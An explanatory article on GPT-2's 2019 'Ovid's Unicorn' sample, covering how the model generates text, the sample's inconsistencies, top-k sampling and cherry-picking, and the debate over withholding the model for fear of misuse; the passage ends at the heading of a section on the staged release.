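# GPT-2's unicorn story ("Ovid's Unicorn", 2019)

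## The text and the model that wrote it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a text from a few sentences of English. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was a blog post with eight samples of the program's writing. The first was a short report about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Readers came to know it as "Ovid's Unicorn", after the animals' name in the story. People wrote the first two sentences, and GPT-2 wrote the nine paragraphs that follow.

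*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) gives the technical details and prints the same text in an appendix. OpenAI did not release the full model, citing the risk of misuse, so most people who read about GPT-2 that month could see only a few printed samples of its output.

### How GPT-2 produces text

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer words consist of several. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

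GPT-2 continues a prompt, which is a text written by a person. It first computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After a prompt about a scientist and a herd of unicorns, for example, "The" is much more likely than "Thursday" to start a new sentence. The software then draws one token partly at random, strongly favoring the likely ones, and adds it to the end of the text. GPT-2 computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the process repeats until the text is long enough. The added text is called the continuation. Because each token is drawn partly at random, the same prompt gives a different continuation each time, and each continuation is called a sample.

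Radford and colleagues write the principle as a product of probabilities:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the whole text, s₁ to sₙ are its tokens, and the vertical bar means "given". A program that can estimate each factor can estimate how probable any text is and write new text one token at a time. Nothing in the product refers to the world outside the text, so a false sentence can get a higher probability than a true one if it is more likely to appear at that point on a web page.

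GPT-2 generates text without a separate outline or a second draft. Each token it adds stays in the text, and every later prediction depends on it. The model can process up to 1,024 tokens at once, and the unicorn report is about 370 words long including its prompt, so all the text so far was available to the model at every step.

Training uses the same operation on text that already exists. The model predicts the next token of a web page, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine the predictions, to make the actual next token more probable. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much data. It was the largest of four versions, the smallest of which had 117 million parameters. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a note, which the blogger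 Willison (2026) reproduced, that training GPT-2 took a week on 32 specialised chips and cost about $43,000. By January 2026 Karpathy could spend three hours and about $73 to train a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

The training text came from web pages linked on Reddit, a discussion site whose users post links and vote on them. Radford and colleagues wanted pages that people had found worth reading, but checking millions of pages by hand would have been too expensive. They therefore took every outbound link that had received at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval, which gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates and cleaning the text, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes, which they named WebText. They left out Wikipedia, because many tests of language models draw on it, and all links from after December 2017.

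OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to write news reports or do any other particular task. It attributed the model's range of abilities to the variety of web pages in its training data, WebText, because such pages naturally contain demonstrations of many tasks. An English article that quotes a French phrase and then translates it, for example, demonstrates translation. Similarly, every news article demonstrates how a news story continues after its opening sentences. WebText certainly contained news, since Radford and colleagues found that it included about 15% of the news documents in one reading test.

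### The prompt and the nine paragraphs

In the prompt, a scientist discovers a herd of unicorns in a remote, previously unexplored valley in the Andes. The prompt ends with the researchers even more surprised to find that the animals speak "perfect English".

GPT-2's continuation begins with the scientist naming the population Ovid's Unicorn, after "their distinctive horn". The animals are silver-white, four-horned and new to science. In the next paragraph, which is one sentence long, the mystery behind "this odd phenomenon" is solved after almost two centuries.

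Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, is exploring the Andes with several companions when they find a small valley with no other animals or humans. It has what seems to be a natural fountain, between two peaks of rock and "silver snow". They go further in. Pérez recalls that from the top of one peak the water looked blue, "with some crystals on top". In the fifth paragraph, the party is astonished to see the herd, which is visible from the air and close enough to touch.

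The scientists examine the animals and discover that the creatures speak "some fairly regular English". Pérez says they have a common language, "something like a dialect or dialectic".

The last three paragraphs concern where the unicorns came from. Pérez thinks they may have originated in Argentina, where people believed they descended from a lost race that lived there before humans arrived. Others think they came from a meeting between a human and a unicorn before civilisation, and Pérez says that in South America "such incidents seem to be quite common". He cautions that only DNA could show for certain whether unicorns descend from "a lost alien race", but he thinks their command of English is a sign of evolution, "or at least a change in social organization".

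### Why it reads like journalism

News reports of discoveries normally have a scientist to vouch for them. In this one, the scientist appears in the third paragraph with his title, full name, discipline and university, and La Paz is indeed in the Andes, where the story is set. After that he is mostly just "Pérez", as he would be in many newspapers. He is quoted directly four times, and the attributions of his views vary as they would in carefully edited news copy ("said", "stated", "according to", "pointed out"). The theories about the animals' origin are all hedged, with phrases such as "may have originated" and "some believe that perhaps". The final paragraph includes the usual caveat that more evidence is necessary and ends with a quotation from Pérez.

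The content in these places is thin. In a real report, an eyewitness quotation usually adds something that only someone at the scene could know. Pérez's first quotation is about the colour of some water that has no further role in the story. But it appears where a quotation belongs, and a reader in a hurry may notice only that.

The prompt's two sentences, written like a press release, had already set the tone and given GPT-2 a good deal of context. "In a shocking finding" and "previously unexplored" are phrases from popular science reporting, and OpenAI described GPT-2 as "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of whatever text it receives. Other samples in the post show the same behavior. A prompt about a stolen train carriage of nuclear material led to statements from government officials, a sentence about Legolas and Gimli led to a battle scene with dialogue, and an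 angry denial that recycling is good led to a long rant. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted Alec Radford, the paper's first author, as saying that GPT-2 performs better with more context in the prompt, down to details like capital letters.

A more suspicious explanation is that GPT-2 copied an existing article and changed some words. It did memorise some texts, and could recite the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in WebText, when given the opening. To see how common this was, Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 continue web pages that it had not seen in training, and measured what share of the eight-word sequences in the results also occurred in the training data. In most samples the share was below 1%, and over 30% of the samples had no overlap. For the human-written continuations of such pages, the median was 2.6%. These figures do not cover the unicorn report specifically,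 but they make wholesale copying unlikely, as does the report's unusual subject.

### Fluency, consistency and truth

Praise for a piece of writing can conflate fluency, consistency and truth. A text is fluent if it is grammatical and sounds natural, even if it contradicts itself or is false. It is consistent if its statements agree with each other, and true if they agree with the world.

The unicorn report is fluent almost throughout. Its sentences are grammatical and vary in length, and words like "however" and "while" appear where a writer would put them. The exceptions are small. The description of the unicorns as visible from overhead "without having to move too much to see them" is clumsy, and "dialect or dialectic" pairs two words that look alike but have little to do with each other (dialectic is a method of argument).

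Consistency is another matter. A slow reading turns up at least these slips:

- The scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn", in the singular, and in the next sentence they have four. A unicorn has one horn by definition. Nor is it clear what Ovid, a Roman poet, has to do with horns.
- The herd was "previously unknown to science", yet there is a mystery about it that has lasted almost two centuries.
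- That mystery is "finally solved" in the second paragraph. In the eighth, the animals' origins are "still unclear".
- Pérez and his companions seem to be on foot, since they climb a peak, but the view of the herd is from the air, and at the same time from within arm's reach.
- The "perfect English" of the prompt becomes "fairly regular English". The scientists also discover it as something new, although it had already astonished the researchers in the prompt.
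- A lost race of people lived in Argentina before humans arrived in the region.
- Unicorns came into being when a human met a unicorn, so there must have been a unicorn before there were unicorns.
- The lost race of people has become a "lost alien race" two paragraphs later. The sentence even contains the word "indeed", as if somebody had already suggested aliens.

A generous reader can explain away some of these slips. If the "people" of the seventh paragraph were aliens, they could have lived in Argentina before any humans, which would resolve two of them. If "the creatures" are only the four-horned breed, they might be hybrids of humans and an older, ordinary unicorn, which would also partly explain their English. The two-century mystery might be a local legend that science had ignored. But each explanation needs a fact that the text doesn't give, and no added fact could make a mystery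 both solved and unsolved. Readers routinely make small corrections like these to human prose because they assume the writer had something definite in mind. They were doing the same for GPT-2's story, though the model had only drawn one likely token after another.

The contradictions also lie close together. The single horn and the four horns appear in neighbouring sentences, and the unicorn that existed before all unicorns appears within one sentence. The whole text fitted within the 1,024 tokens that GPT-2 could use, so the earlier statements were still available to it. More likely, each phrase fitted the wording around it better than it fitted the facts already stated. For example, "before the arrival of Europeans" is a common phrase in writing about South America, and changing "Europeans" to "humans" makes the sentence senseless without disturbing its rhythm. OpenAI's post acknowledged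 a weakness of this sort, which it called "world modeling failures", and gave the example of fires that burn under water.

The news report is false, but GPT-2 is only partly responsible. Unicorns do not exist and no animal speaks perfect English, but both claims come from the human-written prompt. A journalist told to continue the same two sentences would also have had to write something false. It is fairer to judge the continuation by whether it stays consistent with the prompt. By that standard the unicorns are not an error, but the slips in the list are, such as the four horns, because a unicorn has one horn by definition.

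GPT-2 added falsehoods of its own, above all the expert and his quotations. La Paz may have a biologist named Jorge Pérez, but nobody said these things about the herd, which does not exist. GPT-2 wrote them in the same even tone as its true statements, such as that DNA can settle questions of descent. Hugging Face, which hosts GPT-2 for download, quotes a warning from OpenAI's documentation that models of this kind "do not distinguish fact from fiction". This is because training rewarded GPT-2 only for predicting text, whether or not the text was true.

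### News article or story

Radford and colleagues call the text a news article twice. The first time is at the end of their section on memorisation, where, after the statistics on overlap, they remark that GPT-2 can also write news articles about the discovery of talking unicorns. The remark reads like a small joke, but it also serves as evidence against memorisation, because there cannot have been many such articles to memorise. The second time is in the appendix, where they introduce the full text.

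On 15 February, a day after the announcement, Platypus Innovation Blog's *GPT-2* (2019) presented the sample as creative writing and described GPT-2's task as continuing a story. Many later readers have also called the sample a story.

Which faults matter depends on whether the text is read as news, fiction or parody. A news article has to be true, and this one is false from the first line of its prompt. Fiction is free to invent both the unicorns and Dr. Pérez, though readers who accept a talking unicorn will usually still expect its number of horns to stay the same. Comedy can do without even that consistency, and the text is rather good as a parody of science reporting. The remark that meetings between humans and unicorns "seem to be quite common" in South America reads like the deadpan of a practised humorist, and a biologist who takes fluent English for a sign of "a change in social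 organization" would fit in a satirical magazine.

Parody normally implies an author who knows the original and means to mock it. The people who wrote the prompt may have meant to be funny, but GPT-2's training gave it no such aim, and the same process produced both the joke about South America and the confusion about the horns. The text is fiction in the form of a news report, since there was no event, reporter or newspaper behind it. Calling it a "story" leaves open whether it is news or fiction, because journalists call their reports stories too.

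## How the sample was produced and picked

Some of the unicorn story's quality came from two decisions that people at OpenAI made outside the model. They limited each random draw to the 40 most probable tokens and published the best of ten samples.

### Drawing from the 40 likeliest tokens

Top-k sampling draws each next token at random from only the k most probable ones. Radford and colleagues used k = 40 for the unicorn story, so each token came from less than 0.1% of GPT-2's vocabulary.

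For simplicity, suppose k = 3, the text so far ends with "after their distinctive", and GPT-2 assigns the made-up probabilities below.

| Next token | Probability from the model | Probability after top-k, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| horn | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| horns | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| coat | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| accent | 0.06 | 0 |
| all 50,253 others together | 0.14 | 0 |

The software ranks the tokens and keeps the top three, whose probabilities add up to 0.80. It divides each probability by 0.80 so that they add up to 1, then generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 gives "horn", one between 0.50 and 0.80 gives "horns", and anything higher gives "coat". The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure. "Accent" would have worked as a joke about animals that speak English, but it can't be chosen here because k = 3 and it isn't among the top three tokens.

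### Why the most probable text is a bad one

Sampling picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model estimates. The simplest alternative, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, but it can produce repetitive text. In an example from Hugging Face's *How to generate text*, GPT-2 continues a remark about walking a cute dog with greedy decoding. The narrator is not sure of ever being able to walk with the dog, and the next sentence repeats this word for word.

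Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, b, and extends each with possible next tokens. It then multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability of each longer text, and keeps the b most probable. A phrase that starts with a less probable word can therefore be kept if the words after it are probable enough.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried beam search on the unicorn prompt, using the second-largest version of GPT-2 and a beam width of 32. The continuation opens plausibly with a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, by researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México. It then gives the same university as the researchers' second institution and repeats the name, separated by slashes, until the excerpt ends. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov (2023), in *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts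 and Applicability Limits of Language Models*, reprint an example with a beam width of 10, which also soon turns into repetition, with dozens of copies of "of the world to be a".

With wider beams (b = 64 and above), Holtzman and colleagues found a different failure, in which both the second-largest and the full GPT-2 gave the highest probability to ending the text immediately after the unicorn prompt. Long texts are at a disadvantage because every additional token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1.

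The loops also occur because GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it is repeated. Holtzman and colleagues found this by measuring the probability GPT-2 assigned to a phrase after one occurrence, after two, and so on. The pattern held for the vast majority of the phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. Once a phrase has occurred a few times, another repetition is the most probable continuation, so a method that looks for the most probable text keeps repeating it.

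People don't write this way. Holtzman and colleagues compared human and machine text by perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step. They generated passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and also counted how many ended in a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
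| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the whole vocabulary | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Human prose is far less predictable than the output of beam search. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. Similarly, the literary scholar Rita Raley, in *In the Wake of Ovid's Unicorn* (2019), attributed the unicorn report's natural tone partly to small surprises, such as a "natural fountain" where most writers would have put a waterfall.

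Pure sampling, which draws from the whole vocabulary, has the opposite problem and sometimes picks words that don't fit. When Holtzman and colleagues tried it on the unicorn prompt, the output included "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros", a Professor Chuperas Omwell who talks to Sky News, and the unexplained quotation "Lunch, marge." Each unsuitable token has a tiny probability, but there are tens of thousands of them. If their combined probability were 1% at each step, a 100-token text would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Keydana and Luraschi (2019) point out in *Innocent unicorns considered harmful?* that an odd word also influences everything after it.

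Top-k sampling avoids both failures fairly well, but a fixed k suits some places in a text better than others. After "University of La", the token "Paz" might have a probability of 0.97, yet k = 40 still allows 39 other tokens. At the start of a sentence, hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and k = 40 excludes most of them. To fix this, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which sets a total probability p instead of a number of tokens. The software takes tokens in order of probability until their probabilities add up to at least p, then draws from that set. With p = 0.95, it would keep only "Paz" in the first case and perhaps several hundred tokens in the second.

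On a score that combines human ratings with a statistical comparison to human text, nucleus sampling reached 0.97, while top-k sampling reached only 0.19 with k = 40 and 0.94 with k = 640. The score penalises a lack of variety as well as poor quality. Outputs that are too predictable overall are only a small drawback when a single text is published, so the low score for k = 40 matters less for the unicorn story.

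The temperature used for the unicorn story is uncertain. Temperature, the last ingredient in the table, adjusts how strongly the software favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. At t = 0.7, the earlier example's probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. Radford and colleagues give k = 40 for the story but mention no temperature. Holtzman and colleagues, however, cite the GPT-2 paper as an example of combining top-k with a temperature of 0.7.

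Nucleus sampling was introduced two months after the announcement, too late for OpenAI to use it. In a footnote to the post, OpenAI wrote that it had used plain top-k sampling and had "yet to explore more advanced methods", such as beam search. With beam search, GPT-2 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, which suggests that top-k was the better choice.

### One sample out of ten

In its post, OpenAI labelled the unicorn continuation "machine-written, 10 tries". In the paper, Radford and colleagues call it a "cherry pick of 10 samples", so somebody generated ten continuations and chose the one they thought best. The other nine may have been nearly as good or much worse, but neither the post nor the paper includes them.

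The post gives a count for each of its eight samples:

| Prompt | Tries |
|---|---|
| Theft of nuclear material in Cincinnati | first try |
| OpenAI's own description of GPT-2 | first try |
| Legolas and Gimli attack the orcs | first try |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | second try |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| English-speaking unicorns | 10 |
| John F. Kennedy, revived as a robot, gives a speech | 25 |
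| Recycling is bad for the world | 25 |

If each number in the table counts every text generated for that prompt, the eight printed texts were chosen from 70. OpenAI attributed the differences between prompts to how familiar the model was with each topic. It estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about 50% of the time on topics well covered in the training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, and said the model could do badly on highly technical or esoteric material. The table only partly fits this explanation. The robot Kennedy prompt is esoteric, but recycling is an ordinary topic and needed as many tries. Perhaps a convincing rant is harder to generate than a convincing news item, or whoever picked the samples was stricter about the rant.

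OpenAI also admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking", since it had chosen by hand which samples to show, though it believed them "not too unrepresentative". This second round of selection affects even samples produced on the first try. If a prompt produced ten dull texts, OpenAI could leave it out of the post, and those ten failures would not be counted.

How much does picking from ten help? Suppose each sample has a probability p of being good, whatever the picker means by good. The probability that a sample is not good is 1 − p, and if the samples are independent, the probability that none of n samples is good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one good sample is therefore

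1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each sample has a 50% chance of being good, OpenAI's figure for familiar topics, the chance of getting at least one good text in ten samples is 99.9%. If each has a 10% chance, it is still 65%. At 7% per sample it is slightly more than 50%, and at 1% it is just under 10%.

The label "10 tries" is therefore compatible with a very wide range of success rates. It makes rates far below 1% unlikely only if OpenAI did not try many other prompts first. If each sample had a 1% chance of being good, somebody who tried 20 strange prompts, with ten samples each, would have an 87% chance of finding at least one good text. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but the label doesn't rule it out.

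A best-of-ten sample shows that GPT-2 could produce such a text within ten runs, with someone to read the results, but not what a typical run looks like. On average, the best of ten random draws is better than about 91% of what the same process produces, so a reader who takes it as typical will overestimate the model. The picker either did not notice the four horns or did not mind them. It is impossible to know whether the other nine samples were more consistent and less charming.

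### Why unicorns

A story about talking unicorns is harder to dismiss as a patchwork of existing stories than a good continuation of a Brexit story would have been. Radford and colleagues also found low overlap between GPT-2's samples and WebText, which suggests that the model wasn't copying. Those samples came from other prompts but, like the unicorn story, were generated with k = 40.

Their method looks for shared eight-word sequences and ignores capitals and punctuation, so it would catch a copied article with a few words changed but miss a thorough paraphrase. If every twentieth word were different, 12 of every 20 eight-word sequences would still match. GPT-2 tended not to reproduce even memorised text for long. When Radford and colleagues gave it the opening of the Gettysburg Address and sampled from the whole vocabulary, it typically drifted away from the speech within 100 to 200 tokens.

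In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) used a set of tests named RAVEN to compare the novelty of text from GPT-2 and three other models with that of human text. The models' text was less novel than the human text in small-scale structure, such as which words depend on each other, but at least as novel in larger structure, such as the form of whole sentences. The researchers also found rare cases of extensive copying, some of passages more than 1,000 words long. Like the unicorn story, GPT-2's original passages were usually grammatical but fairly often had problems of meaning, including self-contradiction.

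In their appendix, Radford and colleagues present the unicorn story, GPT-2's most famous sample, as an example of robustness. Its prompt is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the texts on which the model was trained. They conclude that GPT-2 can handle such prompts, but add that the quality of these samples is "generally lower".

It is debatable how far the prompt lies outside the training data. Its facts are bizarre, but it follows a familiar form in which scientists find an unknown animal in a remote place and are surprised by its behaviour. WebText must have contained many reports of that kind, and GPT-2 could follow their pattern while changing the animal. The sample is good evidence that the model could combine a familiar form with an unfamiliar subject, but weaker evidence that it could cope with a text whose form was also new.

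Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know who thought of the unicorns. The post and the paper describe the prompt only as "human-written", and none of their nine combined authors, nor anyone else, appears to have published a first-hand account of writing its two sentences. The prompt has a small mistake, "scientist discovered" without an article, which Keydana and Luraschi marked with "[sic]". It looks like it was typed quickly to see what would happen. OpenAI left the mistake in, which suggests that the printed prompt is exactly what GPT-2 received.

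### Unselected samples and reruns

Readers can check the unicorn story against several unpicked samples in the same appendix. Radford and colleagues chose web pages at random from those that GPT-2 had not seen in training, and had the full model and the smallest version continue them, using k = 40 throughout.

The full model's continuations are mostly fluent, but they contain familiar kinds of errors. In a history of a US Army company, a Captain James J. Dall is born in 1829 "during the Revolution" and joins the army at about seven. In a page on Pac-Man, the model adds a ghost named Buster and a safe house whose doors open when the player presses the space bar. In an account of medieval Spain, the Reconquista ends, resumes, and lasts from 1229 to 1492. The smallest model's continuations are noticeably worse. Its continuation of the Spanish page includes a Spanish Empire in the 9th century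 BC and a King Alfred II of Sweden.

These samples make it likely that the unicorn report's fluency was normal for GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 was given 768 tokens of each page, while the unicorn prompt is two sentences long. OpenAI also put unprompted samples in its code repository, and in May 2019 it released about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Readers could use these to judge the general quality of GPT-2's writing, but not how well it usually wrote about unicorns.

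In September 2019, GitHub user leogao2 (2019) posted the output from a new run of the prompt on the smallest model. The text describes a study in the journal Science Advances and quotes Dr. David Siegel of UC San Diego, who calls it "a very exciting discovery". According to the text, the unicorns have lived in the valley for more than 100 years and in the region for thousands, and the Andes are in North America. It never mentions that the unicorns speak English, as they do in the prompt. The article ends after six paragraphs, and the model starts a new one about deaths from alcohol.

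The small model kept the form of the prompt but lost its strangest fact. Its size may not be the only reason, because its settings (a beam of 8, k = 2 and a penalty on repetition) were very different from OpenAI's. Such settings favour safe, generic phrases, which can easily make an article with only one odd fact generic.

Raley tried the full model through a public website in November 2019, the week it was released, and got a text she considered good "after two tries". In that text, a team from the University of Edinburgh has spent months studying the unicorns' behaviour and diet. The animals have "amazing language skills" and are much bigger than cattle. The team's leader, Dr. Michael J. McManus, describes them as giant sheep with mammoth-sized bodies. The researchers name them Santicus and Santicus de Luna, supposedly Spanish and Latin for "small unicorns".

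The passage Raley quotes is about as fluent as the original, and its facts are just as unreliable. If "after two tries" means that one of two samples was good enough to quote, it is also weak evidence about the success rate. Two tries contain at least one good sample 75% of the time at p = 0.5, but only 19% of the time at p = 0.1, so Raley's result favours the higher rate by about four to one. However, it is a single result, judged by a different reader, and her passage is much shorter than OpenAI's.

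The reruns also help show which details the prompt made likely and which were particular to one sample. Beam search produced a university and a journal, pure sampling a Professor Omwell, the small model a Dr. Siegel, and the full model a Dr. McManus. Some scientific authority appears in every rerun, whatever the model size or sampling method, so a figure like Dr. Pérez was almost certain to appear, but none of the reruns mentions Ovid.

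## Reactions, and what the sample could prove about danger

The first readers of the unicorn story soon disagreed about how good the text was and, separately, about how dangerous the model was. Most of them could not rerun the prompt on the full model.

### How readers took the fluency

That week, the technology news site Gizmodo quoted the prompt and the first three of the nine machine-written paragraphs. It said a human could believably have written the story. The excerpt includes the slip about the horns, but the article does not mention it.

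Specialists were impressed too. In *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, reported being "pretty shocked" by the story. Lowe had worked on dialogue systems, and in late 2016 had searched through one system's output for a single plausible sentence. Lowe wrote that just keeping Jorge Pérez's name right throughout the text would have been moderately impressive. The story had "some wobbles in the middle", but Lowe wrote that a colleague who saw it the day before the announcement would not have believed that a program wrote it. Lowe called the result incredible regardless of how much cherry-picking was involved.

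Some journalists with access to the full model were less enthusiastic. In *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, published in The Verge on 14 February, Vincent (2019) wrote that GPT-2's writing was "usually easily identifiable as non-human", because it strayed off topic and lacked overall coherence. Vincent found the model's flexibility more impressive than its fluency. On the same day, MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-2 often produced "superficially coherent gibberish". The Guardian gave GPT-2 the opening line of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to Gizmodo, the narrator of the continuation was at first driving to a new job in Seattle, but within a few sentences was a teacher in rural China in 2045.

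Sebastian Ruder, a language researcher, came close to reconciling these views in a March newsletter, *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*. The long samples, such as the unicorn article, excited him most. They looked extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating".

The story remained well known through the year. In mid-2019 the YouTube channel Computerphile released a video called "Unicorn AI" with Rob Miles, who explains AI safety research to a general audience. In October, New Savanna's *Given that some AI technology can be used for evil ends* (2019) quoted an article on publication norms that called the unicorn text coherent and used it as an example of GPT-2's "impressive feats".

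The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that GPT-2's fluency involved any understanding. In her essay *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk* (18 November 2019), she argued that GPT-2 had no world models, or internal pictures of how things and people behave. Part of her evidence came from Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-2 solved about 70% of them. On a new set, from which researchers had removed word associations that gave the answers away, it solved 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

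Mitchell still took the danger seriously. She gave a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and after several tries it produced a fluent passage of invented medical claims, with links to two real papers on other subjects. The passage contradicted itself about autism, but Mitchell was "unnerved" and wrote that she began to understand OpenAI's hesitation. Her two views are compatible, because a text can mislead readers even if the system that produced it understood none of it.

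### The charge of hype

Many language researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated. In an essay carried by Zeus News, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton complained that the world had "promptly lost its mind". He considered GPT-2 good work, but thought that tens of equally strong laboratories might produce something similar within a month or two. Because the big news stories had appeared at the same time as OpenAI's own post, he suspected a planned media campaign. One of those stories, in The Guardian, had the headline "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse."

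Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, called the decision to withhold the model "Malicious BS" on Twitter. In a second Verge article that month, Vincent (2019) quoted her more measured view that the work was interesting but did not warrant so much media attention. The Next Web observed that news coverage had immediately focused on the withheld model, and that few outlets simply covered the research. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* called the decision the first known case of a major research group citing safety as a reason to keep AI work secret.

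Miles Brundage, an OpenAI researcher who studied AI's effects on society, told Vincent that he understood why some people found the announcement exaggerated. He said OpenAI had meant to describe both GPT-2's abilities and the risks of a broader class of systems, and "should have been more precise on that distinction". OpenAI had also told journalists that the model sometimes broke, and had hoped they would report this more.

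Lowe argued that the issues deserved attention even if OpenAI's main motive was publicity. He thought OpenAI plainly wanted publicity, but that outsiders could not know whether it was the main motive. A laboratory's wish for publicity is a good reason to check its claims about danger, but it doesn't make those claims false.

### What OpenAI's argument needed

OpenAI did not set out its case as a formal argument. Its post and its staff's comments contain four premises, which together support withholding the full model for a time:

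- GPT-2 can write page-length text that readers would take for human work.
- People can produce such text cheaply and steer it toward a message of their choice.
- Spammers, propagandists and harassers would use it.
- A delay costs research less than it saves in harm.

The unicorn story only partly supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-2 could produce samples that "feel close to human quality" over a page or more. Read quickly, the story fits that description. But it was the best of ten samples, and its readers already knew that a program had written it. A report of talking unicorns also could not have deceived many people, whoever wrote it.

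The story is also weak evidence that GPT-2 could be steered to write propaganda. The continuation keeps the subject and tone of its prompt, but a propagandist needs to control what a text claims, and GPT-2 changed even the prompt's "perfect English" to "fairly regular English". OpenAI had better evidence from an experiment in which it fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, which means it trained the model further on that narrower set of texts. It could then generate reviews to match a chosen star rating.

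If anything, the story weakens OpenAI's case about how much labour GPT-2 could save. Gizmodo reported that GPT-2 needed 15 seconds to write a news article for The Guardian. At that speed, ten continuations take two and a half minutes. But ten texts as long as the unicorn report contain over 3,000 words, and a person needs about a quarter of an hour to read them all and choose the best. A practised writer could write a good part of one fake article in that time. GPT-2 would save much more labour if its users could publish its output unread, but a hand-picked sample cannot show whether they could.

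No sample could show what bad actors would do, so OpenAI pointed to existing campaigns that used fake accounts, automated tools and teams of trolls. Its policy director, Jack Clark, compared GPT-2 to the face-swapping software behind deepfakes. After the developers of that software published it, people used it to make pornography of others without their consent.

Whether delaying the model's release was worthwhile depended on how soon others would build similar models and what researchers would lose in the meantime. OpenAI hoped the delay would allow time to discuss publication norms, but it called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

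In the public debate, the story sometimes represented all of this. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* placed Dr. Pérez's remark about "a dialect or dialectic" directly above its section on misuses of GPT-2. This memorable quotation has no bearing on whether anyone would misuse the model.

### Three objections and the replies

Critics objected that outsiders could not check the danger. Ruder wrote that researchers who could not evaluate the model lacked crucial information for discussing malicious uses. EFF, a digital rights organisation, criticised OpenAI for giving the full model to a few journalists but not to the public. Lowe wanted to know how many prompts OpenAI had tried before choosing those it printed, though he thought its raw samples and counts of tries met the standard of other published work.

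Brundage replied that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the problem and was considering inviting more people to test the model. In May OpenAI began sharing the larger versions with partners in AI and security. By August it had partnerships with four research organisations, which studied misuse, detection, bias and readers' reactions. This was an improvement, but OpenAI still decided who had access to the larger versions.

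Other critics said that a shortage of good prose had never limited disinformation. Delip Rao, an expert on text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent that much fake news was pieces copied and pasted from other stories. "You don't need fancy machine learning for that," Rao said. Most spam filters also looked at signals such as a user's IP address and recent activity, so convincing writing alone would not get past them.

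Lowe answered that scale matters more than quality. People are influenced by how many others seem to share an opinion, and an automated system would let a group that can't afford thousands of paid commenters imitate a crowd. Brundage answered that OpenAI was worried about more capable text generators in general, not only GPT-2. That makes the concern more plausible but weakens the case for withholding GPT-2, except as practice for later models.

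OpenAI later moved some way toward Rao's position. In its report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) noted that large platforms relied mainly on signals outside the text, such as IP addresses, timing and links between accounts. They took "some reassurance" from this that better text generation alone would not be enough to enable major misuse.

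The remaining objection was that others could rebuild GPT-2. Anandkumar argued that the computing power needed was beyond most academics but easily available to a determined, well-funded group, such as a state with a propaganda operation. The delay would then hinder the people most likely to study defences rather than those most likely to attack. OpenAI had conceded in its post that some researchers could reproduce the model, and claimed only that withholding it would initially limit how many did. When a reader pointed this out to Lipton, he replied that trying to address an objection was not the same as answering it convincingly.

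Events supported the objection within about six months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of GPT-2's full size and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He explained in *Addendum* that releasing it would not have had the same impact as releasing the original, but would have undermined his message. Two graduate students at Brown University published their replication in August. Mitchell notes that they trained it with student research credits on Google's cloud service and considered publication the best defence against misuse.

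### The staged release

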